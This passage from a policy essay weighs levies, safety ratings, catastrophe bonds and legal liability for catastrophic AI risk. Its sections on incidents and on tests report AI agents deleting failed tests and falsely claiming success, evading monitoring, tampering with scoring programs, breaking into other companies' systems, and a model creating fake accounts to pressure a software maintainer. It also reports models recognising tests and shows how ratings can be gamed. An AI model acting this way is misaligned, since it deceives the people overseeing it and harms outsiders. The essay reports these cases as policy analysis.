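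Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating its own risk, but it could still gain by exaggerating its rivals' risk. Trout sees this as useful because it makes it harder for developers to keep an agreement to give low answers. It could also replace understatement with exaggeration.

If everyone agreed to answer "no" and to predict that everyone would answer "no", the answer would be exactly as common as predicted, so the method would penalise nobody and the fees would fall. A few developers couldn't do this alone, so Trout wants most respondents to be independent experts. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from surveying experts just before the government does. But independent experts may not have seen the companies' internal evidence, which was the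 main reason to ask developers.

The hardest problem to fix is that nobody can check the experts' answers against what happens. An expert who underestimates the risk of a rare disaster may look right for decades, whereas a weather forecaster who keeps predicting dry days in a wet month is soon shown to be wrong. The scoring method pays experts to report what they believe, so if they all share the same mistake, it will pay them for repeating it. Trout says that existing studies of the method are consistent with the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

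### Reactor output and computing power

Trout's own fee has much the same fault as the nuclear fees he criticised, which depended on a reactor's maximum output. Like other charges on computing power, his fee doesn't fall when a developer spends longer on safeguards. The developer also owes it for training the model, before deciding how to release it.

His fee has some advantages over the nuclear one. A developer chooses a size for every new model, rather than only once as a reactor's owner did. The efficiency factor also stops developers from lowering the fee by finding more efficient algorithms. And the fee could fall for everyone if the experts surveyed each year thought the industry had become safer.

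That last feature could give a small group of developers some reason to take care. Suppose five identical firms share one rating, based on their average risk. If one of them cuts its risk from 6% to 4%, the average falls to 5.6% and its own levy falls by $4.8 million, slightly more than it needs to justify the work. With ten firms, it would save only $2.4 million, which is too little. Even with five, the levy would fall only if the experts noticed that the firm had cut its risk.

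Trout mentions individual fees and says developers would learn from the survey which risks to reduce. But his sample question covers any model trained with a given amount of computing power. A better question would be how likely a disaster is with and without a particular safeguard, such as strong protection against theft of the model. The government could then give a discount to developers whose safeguards an inspector had confirmed.

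### What auditors can find out

Bank supervisors rate banks partly by inspecting them, and outside assessors have started to inspect AI developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is encouraging because a fair levy would need one assessor to apply the same standard to all the main developers.

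Its later work shows that such assessments are far from a usable rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, so a deeper audit could do better. Still, an assessor who cannot rule out a serious problem will struggle to say whether one developer's risk is half another's.

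METR had much more access for its next review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a levy doubled at that threshold, a very large bill would depend on a judgement about which well-informed people disagree. The review was also months behind, appearing in November but covering the models as of 15 July.

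METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. A government could still set a levy, because its inspectors could read the evidence without publishing it. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the inspectors were competent or too friendly with the company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument for publishing as much evidence as possible.

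Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing developers' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Auditors can more easily check whether a developer took a specific step, such as testing a model before release. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to do such checks. The insurers did similar checks when they looked at whether a tank had double walls, but they also had records of which tanks leaked, which AI auditors would not have.

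### Counting incidents

A government could charge developers for their past incidents, including near misses. According to CSIS, the Stanford AI Index tracked 362 AI-related incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before. That is enough to learn something from, though most of these incidents presumably have little to do with catastrophes.

The trouble is that developers find many of the incidents themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of what its models did but missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

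If each reported incident had raised Anthropic's levy by $5 million, the wider search could only have cost the company money. A less conscientious developer would have stopped after the first search, or never begun. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on American aviation's reporting system, which pilots trust partly because it protects people who report their own mistakes. A levy based on those reports would undermine that trust. It would be safer to charge developers for incidents they hid and someone else discovered.

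A regulator could also sample what models do in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. With a few thousand sessions from each of two developers, a regulator could tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate, whereas disasters are too rare to compare this way. But the regulator would need access to users' records, and it would have to assume that models which mislead programmers are also more likely to cause serious harm.

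### Scoring models on tests

Tests can already find large differences between models. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a levy would have to rate each model, not just each company.

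These numbers don't mean that one model is 78 times as likely as another to cause a disaster, because the ratio between two models' scores can differ from the ratio between their risks. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical weapons, for example, an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts would be about 51% against the first model and about 95% against the second, less than a twofold difference.

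A levy could work despite that kind of distortion, since it needs to reflect only part of the difference in risk. It would still need some evidence that models with better scores are safer, and there have been too few serious AI incidents to check this. Using a mix of tests would help, because a developer is less likely to score well on all of them by luck.

### Letting investors set the price

A government could get risk estimates from people who would lose money if they were wrong, instead of from officials. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors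 lose it.

Investors want much more than their expected loss to take on such an uncertain risk. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a yearly return of 10–14%, which covers that loss plus another four to six times as much. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover. That is at most a quarter of the damage in the running example, though Reti and Weil expect the market to grow.

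Because the price is high, investors' opinions of a developer's safeguards could matter a great deal. At 12%, the middle of that range, $100 million of cover would cost the developer $12 million a year. If better safeguards halved the expected loss and investors still charged the same multiple of it, the price would fall to 6%, saving the developer $6 million a year. But the price would fall only if investors could see that the safeguards worked.

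Reti and Weil therefore want to tie the price to an independent index of each developer's safety, based on audits and tests by organisations such as METR. Investors would then rely on much the same evidence as a government, and would probably have less of it, since developers would not want to publish their secrets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance industry, likewise concludes that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. The market adds investors with a financial reason to notice when the index is wrong. If nobody would buy a developer's bonds at a plausible price, that would also be a useful warning.

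If the bond pays out after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. It pays sooner if the trigger is losses across the whole industry passing a certain level, but then a careful developer's price depends partly on how careless its rivals are. Reti and Weil acknowledge this and hope the safety index would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

A legislature could require every developer to issue a small bond and use its price to set the levy. But a developer could secretly pay friendly investors to accept a low return, and the smaller the bond, the less this would cost.

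### When the developer can influence the rating

Paying off investors is a form of gaming, in which a developer improves its rating without reducing its risk. Gaming does more damage than random error because the developer chooses it whenever it costs less than being careful.

Suppose the rating in the running example is perfectly accurate unless the firm games it. If the firm spends $40 million on safety, its total cost, including the levy, is $120 million. It could instead spend $20 million on safety and $3 million on coaching its model for the official tests, and still get the same low levy of $48 million. Its total cost would be $119 million, so it coaches the model. The chance of an incident stays at 6%, while the government believes it has fallen to 4%.

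Raising the levy doesn't help. If the government doubled the rate, the firm would pay $96 million whether it earned the low rating or faked it, and coaching would still be $1 million cheaper. In this example, the firm will game the rating at any levy high enough to change its behavior, as long as gaming costs less than $4 million. Doubling the rate solved the problem of a noisy rating by increasing the reward for real safety work, but here it increases the reward for faking just as much.

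AI has an unusual version of this problem, because the model itself may recognise the test. AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, investigated a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who ran it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed report, describes a simulated replay of the incident with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that this person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. Yet when asked directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person, so a rating based on its answers would have been badly wrong.

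A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved much better in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often considered that someone might be testing it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

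None of this shows that a developer set out to cheat. A developer could game a test unintentionally if it kept whichever training methods produced the best scores and some of those methods worked by teaching the model to recognize tests. A levy worth tens of millions of dollars would give the developer more reason to keep those methods without asking why they worked. The differences Gray Swan measured might therefore disappear once the levy depended on them.

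Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes coaching harder. Sampling real use would make it harder still, because a model would have to behave well all the time, not only when it detects a test. Penalties could also help. If the firm that spent $3 million on coaching also faced a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, faking the rating would have an expected cost of $5 million. The firm would then do the real safety work, provided that regulators could catch one such case in ten.

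## Keeping, capping or replacing legal liability

Liability is harder to game than a safety rating because it depends on harm that has already happened. A developer can train a model to pass a safety test, but that doesn't help if the model shuts down a hospital and the hospital sues. A legislature would give up this advantage if it let developers pay into a fund in return for protection from lawsuits. In the running example, the firm stopped spending on safety when a flat levy replaced liability. The United States has made similar bargains with the nuclear power and vaccine industries.

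### What nuclear operators and vaccine makers got

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover a large reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The operator of a large plant must carry about $500 million in private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims but has not set aside money for it.

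For damages below the cap, victims are better off than in an ordinary lawsuit. After a serious release of radiation, the operator can't avoid liability by arguing that it was careful, and the same insurance pays whether the operator or one of its suppliers caused the accident.

Sharing the cost among operators probably weakens the incentive for care more than the cap does. Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of about 94 reactors split the rest, at roughly $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident owes the same amount as any other owner of a single reactor.

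That operator has other reasons to be careful. In a serious accident it would lose a plant worth billions of dollars, and federal inspectors could shut down its other plants. An AI developer whose model helped attackers disable a power grid would still have its data centres and its model, and American developers don't need a licence that a regulator could take away. If Congress gave them the nuclear industry's liability protection, they would have fewer remaining reasons to be careful than a nuclear operator does.

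The US vaccine tax is a closer parallel to a levy that buys legal immunity. In the 1980s, a wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to stop making it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most such claims to a no-fault fund. The fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

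Under the act, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first file a claim against the government in a special court. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. People who reject the outcome can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds, such as a badly made batch. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue a manufacturer for not designing a safer vaccine.

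The tax is flat, so a manufacturer with a safer design pays as much per dose as one with a less safe design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left nobody to ensure that companies kept improving their vaccines. The majority thought federal health agencies could do that. Manufacturers switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after the act had reduced their liability, so the protection didn't stop all progress. But they also had to get every vaccine licensed, and doctors were reporting suspected side effects to a national database.

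Congress also had an unusually good reason to protect vaccine makers. A vaccinated child protects other children, who pay the manufacturer nothing, so when a manufacturer stops production, the public loses more than the company does. Some uses of AI also benefit people who don't pay for them, such as finding flaws in widely used software. But an AI developer earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for what they get, and it can raise its prices to cover the harm it causes.

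### What happened when liability shrank

Neither of those bargains cleanly tests whether protection from lawsuits makes companies careless, because Congress changed the law for a whole industry at once each time. American states have changed the rules for doctors and drivers at different times, which allows a better comparison.

Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), studied five states that, between 2003 and 2005, limited medical malpractice damages for pain and suffering. Negligent hospitals still owed patients their medical costs and lost earnings. They counted preventable harm in hospitals, such as infections and surgical instruments left inside patients, and compared these states with others that did not change their limits. Preventable harm gradually became more common in the five states.

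This is strong evidence that liability can encourage care, particularly because insurers pay most malpractice claims and usually don't charge doctors much more afterwards. AI developers would pay a far larger share of damages themselves, so they may respond more strongly, but they have less experience of being sued.

Some of the precautions that liability encourages are wasteful. American service members can't sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who can be sued may order extra tests mainly to protect themselves. An AI developer might also spend money on warnings and paperwork that do little for safety, so lower spending on precautions after a legislature capped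 liability would not prove that harm had increased.

The evidence on drivers is more mixed. Under no-fault insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurer and usually can't sue the other driver unless the injury is serious. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that insurance made drivers take more risks. Using data from every American state from 1970 to 1998, they also estimated that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation found no such effect. States that adopted no-fault laws may have differed from others in ways that are hard to measure, so neither study is conclusive.

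Even a 6% effect would be notable, because careless drivers can die in a crash, which is a much stronger reason to be careful than the threat of a lawsuit. An AI company's managers are rarely among the victims of its failures, so if they no longer fear being sued, they have less reason than drivers to be careful.

### Why one instrument may not be enough

If liability encourages care, a legislature could keep it and do without a levy or safety rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, weighs liability's advantages against the gaps described earlier, which arise when companies can't pay or victims can't sue successfully. Liability leaves precautions to the companies that understand them best, and it costs less to run because courts act only after something has gone wrong.

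Liability seems only partly suited to AI. Most releases cause no disaster, which favours liability, but the worst harm could exceed what any company could pay. Shavell concludes that a government should normally use both liability and regulation for such mixed risks.

Tracing harm to a developer is already a problem. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer doesn't know that its agents caused harm, a victim without its records, such as a hospital, is unlikely to find out. Strict liability would not fix this, because victims would still have to show who caused the harm.

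Companies with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause need to be charged before it happens. Suppose a firm in the running example is liable for the whole $2,000 million but owns only $450 million. Its first $20 million of safety work cuts the chance of an incident by four percentage points, which saves it only $18 million in expected damages, so it spends nothing on safety. Suppose it must also pay a levy equal to the expected harm beyond its assets. If it spends $40 million on safety, the chance of an incident is 4%, and the levy is 4% of $1,550 million, or $62 million. The firm can afford that, and because the levy falls as the chance of an incident falls, it spends the $40 million. Compulsory insurance with carefully set premiums could have the same effect.

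A company with plenty of money may still choose the wrong amount of care if it can't predict what courts will require. Suppose a court would find the firm negligent half the time if it spent $20 million on safety and 30% of the time if it spent $40 million, and the firm would owe $800 million if found negligent. Its total expected cost is $44 million if it spends $20 million and $49.6 million if it spends $40 million, so it spends too little.

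Courts that make fewer mistakes can lead firms to take too much care. If a firm always loses in court after spending $20 million on safety, loses 70% of the time after spending $40 million, and always wins after spending $60 million, it spends $60 million to be sure of winning. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that rules set in advance can correct the errors that this uncertainty causes. They conclude that a government using both rules and liability should usually require less than the ideal level of care, because the threat of lawsuits will push many companies to do more than the rules require.

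This argument is about safety rules. A flat levy does not provide the same benefit because it does not require a developer to test anything.

### Charging for the same harm twice

Combining liability with a fund charge can also lead a firm to spend too much on safety. Suppose courts make the firm in the running example pay for all $2,000 million of harm, and a fund also charges it for the full expected harm. If the firm spends $40 million on safety, it owes the fund $80 million and expects to pay another $80 million in damages, so in total it expects to pay twice the expected harm.

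One solution is to subtract the firm's payments into the fund that year from any damages it owes. The table shows the firm's total expected cost in millions of dollars under this rule, if it pays both charges in full, and under a rule that charges for the expected harm only once. The lowest figure in each cost column is in bold.

| Safety spending | Chance of an incident | Both charges in full | Levy paid subtracted from damages | Harm charged once |
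|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 400 | 380 | 200 |
| 20 | 6% | 260 | 252.8 | 140 |
| 40 | 4% | 200 | 196.8 | **120** |
| 60 | 3.2% | **188** | **186** | 124 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 192 | 190.4 | 136 |

If the firm faces both charges in full, it spends $60 million, more than the best level of $40 million. Subtracting the levy it has paid from any damages hardly changes this, because the firm pays the levy every year but has only a small chance of ever using the deduction. Instead, the levy on expected harm has to fall by the amount of expected damages, so it should be zero if courts already charge for all the harm.

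A fund could also charge the firm for all the expected harm and then reimburse any damages the firm pays in court. In theory the result is the same, and the firm spends $40 million on safety. But if the firm learns to fake its rating, taking more care no longer lowers its levy, and because the fund covers its damages, the firm has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. If the fund in the original example had charged only for the 60% of the harm that liability did not cover, and left the firm to pay its own damages, the firm would still spend $20 million even after learning to fake its rating.

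Charging the firm twice leads it to spend too much on safety, but the extra spending costs society only $4 million more than it saves. Charging nothing would leave society $80 million worse off than the best outcome. Charging twice causes a larger loss when it stops the firm from releasing useful models. A model that earns $150 million is worth releasing when safety spending and expected harm total $124 million, but the firm would face a bill of $188 million and shelve it.

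### How the oil spill fund works

The United States has combined a levy with liability for oil spills since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. A tax on each barrel of oil, originally five cents and later nine, finances the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund can pay for an immediate clean-up and compensate victims whose claims the polluter has not settled. The government then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

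The polluter is strictly liable up to a cap, which for a ship depends on its size. It loses the cap if its gross negligence or violation of a federal safety rule contributed to the spill. It can also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or refusing to help with the clean-up. Those responsible for most large ships have to show in advance that they could pay up to the cap, which deals with part of the judgment-proof problem.

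The exception for gross negligence matters a lot when the cap is low, because it keeps a firm from being reckless, though it gives the firm little reason to do more than that. Suppose the firm in the running example has a cap of $450 million. With no exception, it would spend nothing on safety. If a court would treat spending nothing as gross negligence and make the firm pay the whole $2,000 million, the firm's expected cost of spending nothing would be $200 million. Spending $20 million and keeping the cap would cost it $47 million, including expected damages, so it would spend the $20 million. It would not spend another $20 million, because that would reduce its expected damages under the cap by only $9 million.

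At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the act capped damages for an offshore rig at $75 million, on top of the full cost of the clean-up. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent. The following year it agreed to pay governments about $20 billion, far more than a company relying on the cap would have expected.

Tankers have spilled far less oil into American waters since 1990, but most of the decline can't be credited to the fund, because tanker spills became rarer worldwide. According to ITOPF, the shipping industry's spill-response organisation, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, and more than half of that fall happened before the American act.

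The same act also forced tankers to switch to double hulls. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) estimated that a double hull reduces the average amount spilled in an accident by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. So a good share of the reduction in spills is due to this safety rule. The tax almost certainly didn't reduce spills, because it is a flat contribution.

The oil fund is still a useful model for AI because its flat levy has operated alongside liability for decades without becoming a licence to pollute. Paying the levy gives an oil company no defence in court. The fund recovers money from polluters where it can, so it speeds up the clean-up without relieving them of the cost. An AI resilience fund could copy both features, but recovering money would be harder because investigators can usually trace oil to a ship, but may not be able to trace an attack to a model.

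### What the AI companies asked for

In September 2026, the American government publicly refused to shield AI developers from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He repeated the point on CNBC a few days later. According to Bessent, the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield" (quoted in Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

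The labs' public requests were different. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to Pringle, the essay suggested that the government would have to help coordinate safety standards and make them binding. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained in a post at the time that AI executives wanted "an antitrust exemption as a reward" (reproduced in Marcus, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026).

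Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so developers that agreed to slow down together could face prosecution or lawsuits. An exemption would protect them from that, but a hospital could still sue them over an attack. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Rivals allowed to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

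OpenAI's record is less consistent. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. But in June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for liability laws that "preserve accountability for severe harms" and opposed blanket safe harbours.

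Bessent was therefore refusing something the labs had not clearly asked for in public that month, although OpenAI had supported a version of it in the spring. He may have known of private requests.

Developers could still gain a narrower shield from liability indirectly. OpenAI also wants a federal law to replace state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. If Congress wrote that provision broadly, a developer could argue that it also blocks ordinary state lawsuits, through which most victims would seek compensation. If Congress wanted to keep liability, it would need to exempt those lawsuits explicitly.

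Liability also can't do everything Bessent expects of it. A court can't award damages after an event that leaves nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives managers no reason to prevent such an event. Marcus agrees that AI companies should be liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The economic theory supports his objection, because liability works least well against the risks that worry people most.

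### The bills in Congress

By late 2026, members of both parties wanted to expand developers' liability. Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make AI companies civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It covers companies that recklessly design an agent and users who recklessly deploy one (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

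Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that spent $20 million on safety when $40 million was justified would probably count as negligent but not reckless, so the bill would mainly affect the worst companies. The bill would do more if it left ordinary negligence claims in place. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing state law could already support lawsuits against AI companies and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

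In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). An earlier draft that Trahan worked on, the Great American AI Act, instead relies on published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties for developers that don't comply, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

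Two older proposals are based on product liability, the law that covers faulty goods. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business that misuses or modifies an AI system can also be liable, but can ask to leave the case if the developer is available and able to pay. This gives businesses a reason to buy from developers that could afford the damages. A 2026 Senate draft combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims with a provision that would override state AI regulation (Barnes & Thornburg).

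None of these proposals has become law, and a lawsuit under any of them would come after the harm. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government act sooner. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This power would help with disasters that no company could pay for, if officials could recognise a dangerous model before its release.

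### Strict liability for catastrophes

The most complete proposal for strict liability is the Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026. It would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over twelve months. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and capable of causing such harm.

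Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. The Future of Life Institute argues that they could hardly prove either when the company holds the evidence. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers, or force victims into private arbitration. Victims could still bring existing legal claims.

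Porcaro thinks courts could reach a similar result without a new law by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. This category traditionally covers activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when done carefully. But waiting for courts would leave developers uncertain for years, and different states might reach different answers.

A resilience fund could bring harm below the bill's threshold for strict liability and so weaken a developer's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose the firm in the running example is strictly liable for all the harm from an incident if it exceeds $1 billion, but otherwise expects to pay only 40%. Public defences then reduce the harm from $2 billion to $900 million. If the firm remained strictly liable, it would spend $20 million on safety, which is the best level with those defences. But because the harm is now below the threshold, the firm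 expects to pay only $360 million and spends nothing on safety. The problem would not arise if the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, because strict liability would then apply regardless of the amount of damage. A legislature could also avoid it by phasing in strict liability as harm increases.

Support for strict liability grew in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Kahn (2026) raises three objections in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*: strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

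The first objection holds for the largest disasters, because even under strict liability a court can't collect money a company doesn't have. Strict liability can also encourage a large developer to put its riskiest work into a small subsidiary or leave it to a start-up, and a court might then be unable to reach the larger company's assets. Regulators could respond by requiring whoever does the risky work to carry insurance, much as oil shippers must prove that they can pay.

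The objection about open source is harder to answer. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and usually earns little from other people's use of it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Suppose a model brings the public $500 million of benefits and causes $100 million of expected harm, but earns its developer only $50 million. Releasing it would be good for society, but a developer liable for the harm would keep it closed. If the expected harm were $600 million, keeping it closed would be the right decision. The bill limits the deterrent to beneficial releases by covering only catastrophes and the largest models.

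The worry about customers' markets presumably arises because a developer would be liable for what happens after another business builds on its model, so it might reasonably want more control over how that business uses the model. It could get that control by offering the service itself, for example by selling legal advice directly instead of supplying a model to a legal software company. That could make the service safer but reduce competition. The risk to competition seems modest under a law limited to catastrophes, since most business software could never cause one.

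### When no company can pay

Gabriel Weil thinks liability can work as a tax on misalignment. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Some disasters would be too large for a court to handle, and this would make the company pay for risking one while it is still able to pay.

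Suppose a model has a 10% chance each year of a failure that does $50 million of damage, and a 0.1% chance of a similar failure that does $500 billion. No company could pay for the larger failure, whose expected cost is $500 million a year. If courts added $5 billion in punitive damages to each smaller failure, the developer would expect to pay that $500 million a year through punitive damages. A $100 million precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $250 million, compared with only $2.5 million under ordinary damages, so the developer would take it.

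The weakness is that the developer is charged only for the small failures. It would save just as much from a $100 million fix that prevented half of them but did nothing about the large one. Under Weil's scheme, courts would therefore have to judge which small failures are real warnings of larger ones. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, and this award would be a hundred times. Congress might be able to authorise larger awards, but the courts could still reject them.

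Punitive damages could help to pay for a resilience fund. Some US states already take a share of punitive awards, and a legislature could direct that share to defences against the kind of failure that led to the award. Unlike a levy on every developer, this would take money only from companies that had lost a case. The income would be unpredictable, so it probably couldn't support a fund on its own.

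*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), which Ben Friedman wrote as a law student, proposes that the company responsible for harm pay as much as it can and that the other frontier developers pay the rest. This is the joint liability proposal mentioned earlier, which would give rivals a reason to watch each other.

Suppose five firms each have $600 million in assets, and an incident at one of them does $2 billion of harm. The responsible firm loses all $600 million, and the other four split the remaining $1.4 billion, paying $350 million each. Acting alone, the firm would spend only $20 million on safety, because spending another $20 million would reduce its expected losses by only $12 million. But the extra spending would also reduce its four rivals' expected payments by a total of $28 million. The rivals could cover the firm's $8 million shortfall and still be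 $20 million better off, or they could threaten to exclude it from shared research unless it spends the extra money itself.

Under Friedman's scheme, a firm would lose all its assets before its rivals paid anything, so it would have no less reason to be careful than it has now. He compares this to an insurance deductible as large as the firm. He also points out that judgment-proof companies already create moral hazard at the public's expense, and that his scheme would shift the expense to rivals, who might act to reduce the hazard.

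Friedman worries that bankruptcy could be the wrong outcome for a company close to a safety breakthrough, since a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. He therefore considers letting rivals pay sooner, possibly as a loan. This would bring back the moral hazard he had removed, because most companies would claim to be too valuable to fail. A loan would reduce that hazard if the company actually repaid it.

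Friedman would divide the cost among rivals according to how risky they are, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue. Like the activity taxes, this formula would not reward care, though it would divide the cost fairly. Most of the incentive to take care under his plan would have to come from rivals watching each other, and Friedman accepts that they will have little reason to do so if courts rarely find developers liable.

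### Protection in return for certified care

A developer could also earn protection from lawsuits by proving that it takes care, rather than by paying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers could not be sued under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for harm, over their customers' misuse of their models. They would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

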